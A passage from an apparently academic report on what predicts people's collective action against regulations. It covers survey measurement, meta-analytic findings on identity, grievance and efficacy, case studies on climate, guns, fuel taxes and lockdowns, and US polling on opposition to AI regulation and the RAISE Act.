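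In the formula, k is the number of statements, and variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people's answers differ. If answers to the statements are uncorrelated, the variance of people's total scores equals the sum of the variances of the individual statements, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, the total scores vary much more and alpha approaches 1.

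Suppose a scale has four statements, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. Their variances add up to 4. Each of the four statements also covaries with the three others, which adds 12 × 0.5 = 6, so the total score has a variance of 10. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80, above the 0.70 that La Barbera and Capone cite as the minimum for a valid scale.

A researcher can raise alpha just by asking more questions. Eight statements that correlate at the same 0.5 would have an alpha of 0.89. Alpha also falls when respondents give similar answers. Pliskin and colleagues' four statements about moral conviction had an alpha of 0.94 among American activists in 2015 but 0.47 among 99 Israeli activists against the occupation, who averaged 6.5 out of 7. The Israeli activists disagreed so little that small random differences in how they filled in the form made up much of the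 variance.

A high alpha does not show that the statements measure one thing, and this matters when researchers merge identification, grievance and efficacy into a single latent factor. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity inferred from what several measures have in common. The three predictors correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 among Pliskin and colleagues' American activists and at 0.71 to 0.73 among sympathisers. When predictors overlap this much, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the estimates can change a lot from one sample to the next. A single factor gives a steadier estimate and removes some of the random error in each scale. It may also suit the view that commitment is one state of mind in which identification, grievance and efficacy occur together.

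Cronbach's alpha would not reveal a problem with merging the activists' scores for identity, grievance and group efficacy. Treating the three scores as three statements on one scale, with an average correlation of 0.65, gives an alpha of about 0.85.

However, merging anger, identification and efficacy into one score discards most of what the theories disagree about. SIMCA and EMSICA differ over whether identity comes before or after anger and efficacy, and a single score can't show that order. It can also hide large differences between groups. The Israeli activists averaged 5.9 for anger, 5.1 for identification and 3.4 for efficacy, or about 4.8 overall. A group that scored 4.8 on all three would get the same merged score, but an organiser would need to persuade only the first group that it could win. In the Israeli sample, anger and identification were related to willingness to act but efficacy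 was not, and a merged score would have blurred that difference.

Researchers can test whether merging measures is justified by comparing how well one factor and several factors reproduce the correlations in the data. La Barbera and Capone ran this test only on the components of identification. On an error index where 0.06 or less counts as good, the single-factor model scored 0.156 and the model with five separate components scored 0.059.

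### Measuring action

Manalastas (2020), in *Why Do People Take Action on Behalf of Groups?*, cites a review that found more than 200 forms of collective action and notes that they range from wearing a badge to setting up a protest camp. Researchers have mostly studied whether people say they would act. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues asked how willing people were to do five lawful things, such as signing a petition or joining a demonstration, and seven that break rules, such as blocking a street. Willingness averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the lawful actions and 2.3 for the rule-breaking ones. Intentions are easy to collect and cover actions that few people ever get the chance to take, but saying yes takes no effort and may feel like the right answer.

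Some surveys ask what people have already done. Turner-Zwinkels and van Zomeren asked how often in the past two weeks respondents had shown support for their party or actively promoted it, on a scale from never to several times a day. The accuracy of such answers depends on respondents' memory and honesty.

Researchers can measure behaviour by ending a survey with a real petition, which fewer people sign than say they would. But signing takes seconds, and the result is only a yes or a no. Donations allow finer distinctions because the amounts vary. In a common design, each respondent receives a small bonus and can donate any part of it to a campaign. Supplying the money reduces the effect of income, since a $20 gift from their own pocket is a bigger sacrifice for a student than for an investor. But supplied money is also easier to give away, so this method may overstate what people would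 donate of their own.

Records of participation, such as hearing sign-in sheets or witness lists, are the hardest evidence to fake. However, they are scarce, and they don't show people's motives unless participants also agree to fill in a questionnaire. A witness list may not distinguish paid lobbyists from volunteers.

### A questionnaire about the RAISE Act

The table adapts these measures to New York's RAISE Act as an untested illustration. Respondents would first read a neutral description of the act and say whether they favour or oppose it. Their answer would determine which version of the statements they see, and they would rate each statement from 1 to 7.

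| What it measures | Version for opponents | Version for supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: solidarity | I feel a bond with other people who oppose the act. | I feel a bond with other people who support the act. |
| Identification: centrality | Opposing the act is an important part of how I see myself. | Supporting the act is an important part of how I see myself. |
| Perceived unfairness | The act is unfair to people like me. | Trying to overturn the act is unfair to people like me. |
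| Anger | I am angry at the legislators who passed the act. | I am angry at the companies that want to overturn the act. |
| Group efficacy | Together, opponents can get the act overturned. | Together, supporters can keep the act in force. |
| Participative efficacy | My own efforts would help the campaign against the act. | My own efforts would help the campaign for the act. |
| Identity consolidation efficacy | Campaigning against the act brings its opponents closer together. | Campaigning for the act brings its supporters closer together. |
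| Intention | In the next three months I would attend a hearing to oppose the act. | In the next three months I would attend a hearing to defend the act. |
| Behaviour | A real petition asking Congress to override the act | A real petition asking Congress to leave the act alone |

The first difficulty is choosing which group to name. The table uses an opinion-based group, for the reasons McGarty and colleagues gave. But *Who cares about groups?* (Kuppens, 2026) points out that researchers generally measure identification with one specific group at a time, and a person may care a great deal about a group the survey never mentions. A developer devoted to the open-source community could score 2 on the first row and still be the person in the sample most likely to testify. Asking about "open-source developers" as well would reveal that attachment. The survey may also overstate identification,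 since someone who first heard of the act a minute earlier may politely agree that she feels a bond with its opponents. An option to say "I don't think of these people as a group" would help to identify such respondents.

The anger row is based on the assumption that opponents blame legislators and supporters blame companies. If opponents were angrier, their grievance might be stronger, or politicians might just be easier to be angry at. It would be fairer to ask both sides how angry they are at the same groups, including state legislators, Congress, the large AI companies and AI safety organisations.

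Success is even harder to define comparably for both sides. Opponents might count repeal, an override by Congress, an exemption for small developers, or discouraging other states from copying New York. Supporters succeed if nothing changes, so they may agree with the efficacy statement because the law already exists rather than because they have confidence in their group. A survey can get around this by asking how likely the preferred outcome is if the group campaigns and if it does nothing. A supporter who answers 80% and 75% thinks her side's campaign raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. An opponent who answers 30% and 5% thinks her side's campaign raises it by 25 points, although she expects to lose.

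### Finding enough opponents

However good its questions are, a survey needs enough opponents to answer them. Suppose that 8% of the 1,330 respondents to a general survey, or about 106 people, say the government has done too much to regulate AI, a share that real polling has produced. When the true correlation is small, the standard error of a correlation (its typical sampling error) is roughly 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of people. That is about 0.10 for the 106 opponents, against 0.03 for the full sample. If the survey found a correlation of 0.20 between identification and willingness to act among opponents, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.39, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

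Separating the effects of identification, anger and efficacy requires a larger sample. If all three correlate with one another at 0.72, as they roughly did among Pliskin and colleagues' sympathisers, the variance of each estimated effect is about 2.5 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The survey's 106 opponents would then give only about as much precision as 42 opponents whose answers on the three measures were uncorrelated. If one opponent in twenty had ever acted on their opposition, the survey would include about five activists.

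Halving the standard error requires four times as many opponents, about 425. A larger general survey would need about 5,300 full interviews to find that many, and researchers have cheaper options.

Oversampling means interviewing extra people from places or occupations where opponents are common, then giving each of them less weight in estimates for the whole population. If 24% of software developers opposed AI rules (an invented figure), 442 extra interviews with developers would double the number of opponents in the sample. However, half of those opponents would then be developers, whose reasons may be unusual, and the unequal weights would cancel some of the precision gained from the extra interviews.

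Screening means asking a large sample one short question and giving the full questionnaire only to those who qualify. It finds opponents in every occupation, including the many who have never joined anything, whom researchers need to compare with those who have. Its weakness is that careless answers let in people who aren't opponents. Out of 5,300 people screened, about 425 would be real opponents. If 2% of the other 4,900 ticked the wrong box, they would add 98 false ones, nearly a fifth of the final sample.

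Membership lists reach people who have already shown interest in a cause. For the climate survey, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, Extinction Rebellion UK emailed 160,103 subscribers, of whom 1,662 started the questionnaire and 1,375 remained after checks. A general survey would reach almost none of these people. But a list leaves out people who never joined, so researchers cannot use it to learn what separates joiners from everyone else. Subscribers also resemble one another, which tends to weaken the correlations between the traits and attitudes being measured. The organisation must also agree to send the email, and a campaign against AI rules that consists mainly of donors and advertisements may have no useful list.

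The best design for studying who acts probably combines a list sample with a screened sample and gives both the same questionnaire. Pliskin and colleagues came close to this by surveying activists and sympathisers in parallel. The activists averaged 4.7 out of 7 on identification and the sympathisers 3.1, a gap that surveying only one group would have missed.

### What can distort the results

When one questionnaire measures both the predictors and the outcome, anything that affects how people fill in forms can make the two look related. For example, some people tick high numbers whatever the question. If that habit accounted for a fifth of the variance on each of two scales, it would produce a correlation of 0.20 between them even if they were otherwise unrelated. That is as large as the effect that was hard to detect in the survey of 106 opponents. Mixing positively and negatively worded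 statements reduces the problem a little, but taking the outcome from another source, such as a petition or an attendance record, reduces it much more.

Reverse causation is a bigger worry for identity, because people who go to meetings make friends there and come to think of themselves as campaigners. Turner-Zwinkels and van Zomeren surveyed party supporters in mid-October 2016 and again just before the November election. In the October answers alone, people one standard deviation higher on politicised identity scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on how often they campaigned. When the researchers used October identity to predict November campaigning and controlled for October campaigning, the figure fell to 0.22. The second figure is the better guide to what identity adds, though it could also reflect something the survey missed, such as a friend urging someone to campaign. Emotions can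 also follow from intentions. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest that people who already plan to break the law may describe the authorities as contemptible to justify it.

People who answer a survey invitation differ from those who ignore it. About 1% of the people on Extinction Rebellion's subscriber list started the survey, and 44% of those in the final sample were 65 or older, compared with 8% of people surveyed at the group's protests in 2019. People who had left the list, perhaps because they feared arrest, could not answer. A survey that recruited AI opponents through social media would probably attract the angriest of them, as well as some people who enjoy taking surveys.

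Better scales cannot solve the measurement problem that paid campaigns create. If researchers surveyed people who had only watched a super PAC's advertisements and found little identification or anger, they would learn that the campaign had not created a movement, but not how likely it was to defeat the law. Researchers can also overestimate the number of committed opponents if they count everyone an advertisement reached or every identical letter it generated. It would help to ask respondents who had asked them to act, and whether anyone had paid them or written their letter for them. A letter that a company drafted is much weaker evidence of identity or grievance than one the sender wrote.

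## Evidence from climate, gun and vaccine disputes

Researchers have asked such questions of many groups, such as students, nurses, farmers, gay men, ethnic minorities and members of peace movements. Two large reviews combine the results and show how strongly identification, grievance and group efficacy are associated with collective action in general. Neither review gives separate results for people who resist a safety rule. The nearest evidence on them comes from disputes over climate policy, fuel taxes, guns and pandemic restrictions.

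### What the two reviews found

Van Zomeren and colleagues converted 245 results from 182 samples into correlations so that they could average earlier studies that had used different questions. The average correlation with collective action was 0.38 for identity (64 samples, 10,051 people), 0.35 for injustice (65 samples, 15,855 people) and 0.34 for efficacy (53 samples, 12,758 people). Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium and one of 0.5 large.

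The correlation of 0.38 for identity means that identification accounts for about 14% of the variation between people in collective action (0.38² = 0.14). If both measures follow a bell curve, 62% of the more strongly identified half of a group will also be in the half that does more for the cause, compared with 38% of the less identified half. Identification therefore helps predict who will act, but predictions about individuals will often be wrong.

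Individual studies varied widely around these averages. Correlations with action ranged from −0.28 to 0.73 for injustice, from −0.23 to 0.82 for identity and from about zero to 0.80 for efficacy. Some of this variation depends on what researchers measured. Anger and other feelings of injustice had an average correlation of 0.49 with action, compared with 0.34 for an unemotional judgement that the group's treatment was unfair. Identifying with a movement had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for identifying with the disadvantaged group.

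Injustice and efficacy were also substantially more strongly linked to collective action for incidental disadvantages (0.41 and 0.39) than for structural ones (0.28 and 0.25), but the link with identity was almost the same for both (0.40 and 0.39). Occupational groups such as farmers and nurses showed some of the strongest links with injustice (0.46) and efficacy (0.45). It is hard to tell which of these features matters, because most disputes that involve an occupation also concern a sudden imposition. Van Zomeren and colleagues advise caution about all such comparisons for this reason.

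The later review, Agostini and van Zomeren's *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (2021), gathered 1,235 results from 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added moral conviction to the other three predictors. All four had medium-sized links with collective action. The great majority of the studies could not establish cause. In those studies, the average correlation was 0.40 for identity, 0.37 for injustice, 0.37 for efficacy and 0.35 for morality, according to the review's online supplement, headed *Coding Western vs. non-Western*. These figures are close to the earlier ones, although the number of studies had more than doubled.

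The spread of correlations did not shrink as the evidence grew. A rough calculation from the supplement's figures suggests that the true correlation for identity in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and about 0.7. The ranges for the other predictors are similar. So a survey of a group that nobody has studied, such as opponents of an AI law, would probably find a positive correlation, but not necessarily a large one.

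Selective publication of successful studies does not seem to have exaggerated the review's results, since the unpublished studies found stronger links than the published ones (0.50 against 0.38 for identity). A narrower concern is that only 29 of the 264 identity results that the supplement assigns to a country or region come from outside the West, while 69 come from the United States.

### From willingness to behaviour

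Most studies in both reviews measured what people said they were willing to do. The correlations are lower in the studies that measured behaviour, even though many of those relied on people's own reports.

| Predictor | 2008 review: willingness | 2008 review: behaviour | 2021 review: willingness | 2021 review: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
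| Efficacy | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Moral conviction | not included | not included | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In the 2021 figures, efficacy accounts for 16% of the differences in willingness but only about 6% of the differences in behaviour. Identity accounts for 18% of the differences in willingness and 9% in behaviour. Moral conviction accounts for nearly as much of the differences in behaviour as in willingness, but its behaviour figure is based on ten results, compared with 72 for identity, and could easily change.

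The drop has several possible causes. A single petition or march is a noisy measure of commitment, because illness, work or bad weather can keep a committed person at home. People who want to look consistent can also match their stated intentions to the attitudes they have just reported, which is harder to do with a record of what they did.

A correlation of 0.30 looks even weaker when few people act, because most strong identifiers still do not act. Suppose that 5% of a group attend a hearing, and that the tendency to attend has a correlation of 0.30 with identification. About 8% of people one standard deviation above average in identification would attend, compared with about 2% of those one standard deviation below.

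These correlations also vary by type of action. In the 2021 review, the correlation with identity was 0.41 for non-violent action and 0.26 for measures of action that included violence. For moral conviction, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.19. Identity had a slightly stronger correlation with online action (0.45) than with offline action (0.39), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

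### How much the predictors explain together

The predictors overlap, so their separate contributions cannot be added up. Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated the paths in the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA) from 27 samples, totalling 3,084 people, with measures of identity, injustice and efficacy. The direct path from identity to action was 0.21. Identity also had a path of 0.26 to injustice and one of 0.19 to efficacy, and each of those had a path of 0.28 to action. Multiplying the coefficients along each indirect route and adding the direct path gives a total effect of about 0.34 for identity, of which nearly two-thirds is direct.

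The three predictors correlated with one another at only 0.12 to 0.26 in the pooled samples, but at above 0.6 among the American activists whom Pliskin and colleagues surveyed within a single movement. One explanation is that people who feel part of an established movement have also learned its complaints and its optimism. The three may be less correlated in a new dispute, which would make it easier to tell which of them matters.

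The three predictors in the 2008 model together explain about 27% of the variation between people in collective action. Agostini and van Zomeren found the same figure with far more data. Identity alone explained about 18%, and adding injustice and efficacy raised this to 27%. Adding moral conviction did not increase the total, but it helped to explain why some people identified more strongly with their group, or felt more wronged or more confident, than others. The remaining variation, nearly three-quarters, comes from measurement error and factors the models omit.

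### Climate sceptics and believers

Much of this research concerns people who want government to do more. Climate sceptics are a better comparison for opponents of AI rules because many of them want government to do less. Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2015) tested whether the same factors predict action on both sides of the climate dispute in *Public division about climate change rooted in conflicting socio-political identities*.

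They argued that the climate dispute, like the abortion dispute, is a conflict between two groups defined by opinion. A male Catholic Republican is more likely than most Americans to oppose abortion, but the conflict is not between Catholics and everyone else, or between men and women. Likewise, climate sceptics tend to be Republicans and believers tend to be Democrats, but party alone does not define either group.

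The researchers recruited 120 sceptics and 328 believers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read a short introduction to the debate and chose the label closer to their view. The two groups were similar in education and average age (about 34 and 33). About 68% of sceptics preferred the Republicans and 27% the Democrats, while 80% of believers preferred the Democrats.

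Everyone then answered ten questions about identification with their own side, three about anger at the opposing group and three about group efficacy. The researchers combined these into one latent factor, which they called group consciousness. They said they did this because existing models disagree about which of the three comes first, and a single factor let them avoid choosing.

The researchers measured action in two ways. They asked 13 questions about willingness to take social and political action for the cause, and they let each participant direct a real donation of up to one dollar, which the researchers paid. Believers could give to the Climate Reality Project, a group led by the former vice-president Al Gore, and sceptics to the Heartland Institute, a think tank known for promoting climate scepticism. Any money a participant did not give to the cause went to an animal welfare charity.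 Because nobody could keep the money, the donation measured how much people preferred their cause to another good one, not what they would sacrifice for it.

Group consciousness predicted both willingness and donations, among sceptics and believers alike. None of the participants came from a climate campaign, so the result suggests that the predictors work among ordinary people who hold a view, not only among activists. It also suggests that they work for people who want to stop a policy.

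The sceptics were less committed than the believers, however. On seven-point scales, they averaged 3.8 for identification, compared with 4.1 for believers, and 4.3 for efficacy, compared with 4.9. The largest gap was in anger, at 2.8 against 4.1. Sceptics were also less willing to act (3.1 against 3.7) and gave less money (46 cents on average against 59). People who doubt that a problem exists may have less to be angry about than people who think others are making it worse. The sceptics' views also varied widely. A standard classification put 37% of them in its "dismissive" category, but 24% were "cautious", as were 26% of the believers.

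Party identification predicted group consciousness among believers but not among sceptics. The sample is too small to conclude that sceptics form a group independent of party. A correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be distinguishable from zero among the 120 sceptics, compared with about 0.11 among the 328 believers, so a link of the same strength could be significant for believers and not for sceptics. The study did not report a direct test of whether the two groups differed. Moral values, such as respect for authority among sceptics and fairness among believers, had no significant link with group consciousness in either group.

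Other limits apply to both groups. Volunteers on a paid website may differ from other Americans who hold the same opinion. The survey took place only once, so reverse causation is possible. The merged factor combines identification, anger and efficacy, so it is unclear which of them mattered most.

That last limit undermines the paper's practical advice. Bliuc and colleagues warned that mocking sceptics would make them angrier and so more likely to act. They suggested that a more plausible way to reduce opposition was to persuade sceptics their efforts were unlikely to stop climate policy. This assumes that sceptics' sense of efficacy is a separate cause that campaigners can reduce, but a single factor measured at one time is no evidence for that. The advice, if sound, would also work for the other side, since the Heartland Institute could discourage believers by telling them their marches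 are futile. Neither side could honestly tell its opponents that they cannot win unless it were true.

### Where group efficacy did not predict action

The Extinction Rebellion survey is a further reason to doubt the advice. Among its 1,375 respondents, political efficacy did not predict willingness to take either lawful or rule-breaking action. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues tested the two separately, and both estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a small link. Identity consolidation efficacy mattered more for lawful action, and participative efficacy mattered more for rule-breaking.

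The other standard predictors did little better. Past participation alone accounted for 11% of the differences in willingness to take lawful action. Adding concern about the climate, identification with the movement and the three kinds of efficacy raised this to only 16%. In the full model, people one standard deviation higher in identification were 0.06 standard deviations more willing to act lawfully. Identification did not significantly predict willingness to break rules, although according to the paper's discussion it predicts both kinds of action.

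Anger and outrage at the treatment of protesters were more strongly linked to lawful action (0.17). The strongest predictor of rule-breaking was personal experience of surveillance, arrest, fines or jail (0.30). People who felt more contempt for the authorities were more willing to break rules, while those who felt more fear were less willing. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues read this as a sign that punishing committed activists can strengthen their resolve. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are willing to break rules are more likely to have been arrested. The survey took account of how much people had taken part in group activities such as organising events and sharing petitions, but not of earlier rule-breaking.

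The weak results for efficacy and identification have two plausible explanations. Activists who have won few political victories may stop treating victory as their reason to protest. Subscribers may also resemble one another, which would weaken correlations, though this explains the result for identification better than the one for efficacy.

Similar results come from countries where protesters face severe punishment, which Ayanian and colleagues studied in *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021). *A fight against all odds?* (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025) reports that political efficacy was unrelated to willingness to act in that study, while participative and identity consolidation efficacy mattered more. It also cites research in which people with less political efficacy were more willing to take extreme action, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to lose. A campaign that convinces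 its opponents that ordinary lobbying is hopeless might therefore lead some of them to turn from writing letters to sabotage.

### What experiments say about cause

In their 2008 review, Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to establish whether injustice, efficacy and identity cause collective action by comparing causal studies with other studies. They counted a study as causal if its researchers had altered the predictor or measured it before the action. The average correlations were almost identical for injustice (0.37 and 0.36) and for efficacy (0.36 in both). For identity, the correlation was lower in the causal studies (0.30 against 0.41), though the difference could be due to chance. They concluded that all three predictors cause collective action.

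In the 2021 review, only six results for identity, nine for injustice and seven for efficacy allowed a causal interpretation, out of more than 200 for each predictor. Their averages were similar to those of other studies but had wide margins of error. For injustice, the plausible range was 0.15 to 0.41. Most of the evidence supporting the models is therefore still correlational.

Dono and colleagues tested cause and effect directly in two experiments using invented news articles about climate protests. The first had 169 participants in Britain, mostly young women who had responded to university and social media announcements. The second had a broader sample of 267, recruited through an online research company. In each experiment, a random half of the participants read about real protests that had succeeded, with an invented expert saying that protest works. The rest read about failures, with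 an expert saying that it does not. The researchers separately varied whether the police in another article treated protesters aggressively or respectfully.

Reading the articles about successes raised people's ratings of the political efficacy of climate protest by 0.61 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second. It did not significantly change their willingness to take part in lawful or rule-breaking action in either experiment. The difference for lawful action was close to significant in the first experiment (p ≈ 0.06) but not in the second (p ≈ 0.67).

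These experiments are evidence against a large effect of efficacy but are compatible with a modest one. In the 2008 model, the path from efficacy to action was 0.28. If that is the true causal effect, raising efficacy by 0.69 standard deviations should raise willingness by about 0.19. An experiment with 267 people would detect a difference that small only about one time in three. Researchers would need roughly 900 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

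Dono and colleagues did find indirect effects. In the first experiment, reading about successful protests made people more confident that protest strengthens the movement, and people with that confidence were more willing to take lawful action. In the second, the articles made people more confident that their own contribution mattered, and this went with greater willingness to take both lawful and rule-breaking action. This is weaker evidence than the word "experiment" suggests. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so the articles caused the change in belief, but the link between these beliefs and willingness to act is only a correlation. The belief involved also differed between the two experiments, which makes each indirect effect more likely to be a chance finding.

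In the second experiment, people who identified weakly with the climate movement felt less moral obligation to act after reading that protest works, while strong identifiers did not. This resembles Olson's free-riding, and it may help explain why raising perceived efficacy had no overall effect, since it could encourage some people and make others feel less obliged. If so, Bliuc and colleagues' advice to discourage sceptics might have the opposite effect on those who identify weakly with their movement, who could feel more obliged to help a struggling cause.

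The articles about the police had a similar effect on grievance. Participants who read about aggressive policing were more outraged, averaging 4.2 out of 5 against 2.6 in the first experiment and 3.4 against 2.7 in the second. Outraged people were more willing to act. But the articles about aggressive policing also made people in the first experiment less sure that their own contribution mattered, and people in the second less sure that protest builds a movement, and overall willingness to act did not change. A single event can therefore increase one motive and reduce another, which makes it hard to predict participation from the size of the scandal.

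Dono and colleagues suggest that asking about an upcoming demonstration instead of climate action in general might have shown a clearer effect. That seems right, because a reader who has just learned that protests work still needs a protest to join, and a news article does not provide one.

### Resistance to rules

Economists and political scientists have studied opposition to taxes, gun laws and pandemic restrictions. The three studies below use their own measures, so they do not test SIMCA, but they do concern people resisting something a government wanted to do.

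#### Fuel taxes in France

In November 2018, protesters in yellow safety vests began blocking roads across France over a planned rise in fuel taxes, and the government dropped the rise the next month. Shortly afterwards, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked a representative sample of about 3,000 people about a carbon tax whose revenue the state would return in equal payments to every adult (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). Most households would gain from such a scheme, because richer people generally spend more on energy and so pay more of the tax, but about seven in ten respondents rejected it.

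Much of the opposition to the carbon tax came from people's belief that it would cost them money. Douenne and Fabre asked people how the tax would affect their household's finances and compared the answers with estimates for similar households. People overestimated their losses, wrongly thought that the tax would hit the poor hardest, and doubted that it would help the environment. When people changed these beliefs, support rose substantially.

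Douenne and Fabre gave some respondents information about the carbon tax's likely effects, but it changed their beliefs only a little. Opponents tended to discount good news about the tax. Douenne and Fabre suggested distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as possible explanations. If motivated reasoning is the right one, people's expectation of losing money is partly a result of their opposition as well as a cause of it.

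An expected loss to one's own household is a personal grievance, while the belief that the tax was unfair to the poor is closer to a group grievance, the kind that relative deprivation theory links to collective action. The study explains who disapproved of a policy, but not why some of them joined the weekend protests at roundabouts. It is still a useful warning that a policy's actual costs may be a poor guide to who feels wronged by it.

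#### Gun owners in the United States

Opposition to gun control has lasted for decades, giving its organisers time to shape how supporters see themselves. In *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2019), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argued that the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group, built a group identity around owning a gun and used it to mobilise people.

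Lacombe measured identity by analysing texts rather than using a psychological scale. He examined nearly eighty years of editorials from *American Rifleman*, the NRA's magazine, and letters about guns to four major newspapers. The editorials described gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic citizens and their opponents as a threat to that way of life. Letters against gun control used much of the same language about gun owners. Letters in favour of gun control relied much less on any shared identity.

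In this case identity is the main predictor, and an organisation helped to produce it. Neither SIMCA nor the encapsulation model (EMSICA) fits this exactly, because both describe participants' psychology and largely leave out who supplies the group's self-image. The case also combines theories that researchers often treat as rivals. The NRA had money, staff and a magazine, as resource mobilisation theory predicts, and it offered members individual benefits, as Olson's theory predicts. It used some of those resources to make gun owners feel like a distinct people under threat.

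The letters come only from people who were already acting, so they cannot show what distinguishes these people from gun owners who never write. Newspaper editors also choose which letters to print. Similar wording in the letters and the magazine could reflect influence in either direction, because magazine editors who want to keep members have good reason to repeat what members already say about themselves. But the texts cover a longer period than any questionnaire could. This long record suggests that an identity strong enough to sustain opposition may take decades to build, and that whoever builds it has to keep publishing.

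#### Pandemic restrictions in Germany

Protests against lockdowns, and later against vaccine requirements, drew people who had never campaigned together before. Sophia Hunger, Swen Hutter and Eylem Kanol studied potential support for these protests in *The mobilisation potential of anti-containment protests in Germany* (2023), using repeated surveys from 2020 and 2021. About one respondent in five sympathised with the protesters, and about 60% of the sympathisers, or roughly 12% of all respondents, said they were willing to join a protest. The share who marched was almost certainly lower.

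The most important predictors, measured with ordinary survey questions about political attitudes, were distrust of political institutions, far-right views, and giving priority to personal freedom. Distrust overlaps with grievance, because a person who thinks the government is dishonest will probably see its restrictions as unjust. But distrust is broader than anger at a particular rule and exists before the rule does, so people who distrust the state need much less persuading that a new restriction wrongs them.

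This may be how opposition to a new rule can form quickly without an organisation like the NRA. The lockdowns were too recent for anyone to have built an identity around opposing them, but the sympathisers already shared a distrust of government. This is also a reason for researchers studying people who oppose a regulation to ask about trust in government, since they could otherwise mistake general distrust for an objection to the rule itself.

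## Surveys of who opposes AI regulation

About one American in twelve says the government has done too much to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The centre asked 1,320 adults the same question in June and July, and the figures were 68%, 22% and 8%. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both rounds and breaks the answers down by party, use of AI and age.

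| Group | "Too little": spring, summer | "Too much": spring, summer |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65%, 68% | 8%, 8% |
| Democrats | 77%, 80% | 9%, 8% |
| Independents | 61%, 61% | 8%, 10% |
| Republicans | 53%, 58% | 7%, 9% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 67%, 71% | 14%, 13% |
| Light users | 70%, 70% | 8%, 8% |
| Heavy users | 60%, 63% | 5%, 6% |
| Aged 18–29 | 70%, 74% | 10%, 9% |
| Aged 30–49 | 57%, 64% | 12%, 12% |
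| Aged 50–64 | 65%, 67% | 6%, 5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 73%, 70% | 3%, 6% |

The summer round included only 157 independents and 253 non-users, so their "too little" figures could be off by seven to ten points.

The share who said "too much" hardly changed between the rounds, but the people who said it may have changed. The centre interviewed 1,241 people both times and reports correlations between their two answers on four other questions, ranging from 0.55 for views on local data centres to 0.66 for how often people used AI. It doesn't report one for the regulation question. If saying "too much" were as stable as views on data centres, about four in ten of the people who said it in spring would have given a different answer by summer. People who drop an opinion within four months are unlikely to have seen it as part of their identity.

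Over the same months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Unease about AI's infrastructure can therefore grow quickly while the number of people who think AI is over-regulated stays the same.

The 8% probably understates how many people would oppose a strict new law, because the question was about what the government had done so far, and Congress had not passed a general AI safety law. Some of the 22% of adults who thought in summer that the present rules were about right might well object to a ban on risky releases like the one in SB 1047, but nobody asked how they would react to a particular bill.

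### How the wording changes the answer

*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Democratic-aligned pollster Navigator Research, reports on a simpler question. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. That 12% is higher than Annenberg's 8%, but the surveys also differ in timing and sample.

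Other polls ask voters to choose between government regulation and self-regulation by companies. In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. People who prefer self-regulation may still want strict standards, and people who choose the government may simply trust companies less. Some voters also reject the choice. Julie Durham, a Republican who uses ChatGPT daily, told the newspaper that responsibility has "got to be dual".

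Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of respondents to an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. This may be lower than the earlier figure of about two-thirds because the question included the word "strictly", but opinion could also have shifted between 2025 and 2026.

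The pace of AI is a separate question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The AP-NORC and Annenberg polls questioned different samples, and there are good reasons, set out below, to doubt that this 8% overlaps much with Annenberg's 8%.

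In a spring Annenberg survey, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were not sure. A campaign to pre-empt state laws with a single national standard can therefore claim some public sympathy. However, people who want Washington to lead may also want stricter rules than any state has, and the question did not mention cancelling state laws before a federal one exists.

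### Majorities in both parties, with a large gap

In spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 24 points. The gap was 22 points in summer. Most Republicans wanted more regulation, but Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to want it, so headlines can accurately cite the same survey as evidence of either bipartisan agreement or a partisan divide.

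Nearly all of the gap comes from Republicans being more likely to think the government had done about the right amount. In spring, 38% of Republicans thought so, compared with 13% of Democrats. Similar shares, 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats, said it had done too much, so party barely predicts opposition. Republicans may have been more satisfied because they were judging a Republican administration. If so, the gap might shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, whatever the rules were.

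The share of independents answering "too little" depends on whether the group includes people who gave no party. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, left them out and reported 72% of 115 independents. The later edition included them and reported 61% of 162 from the same spring survey.

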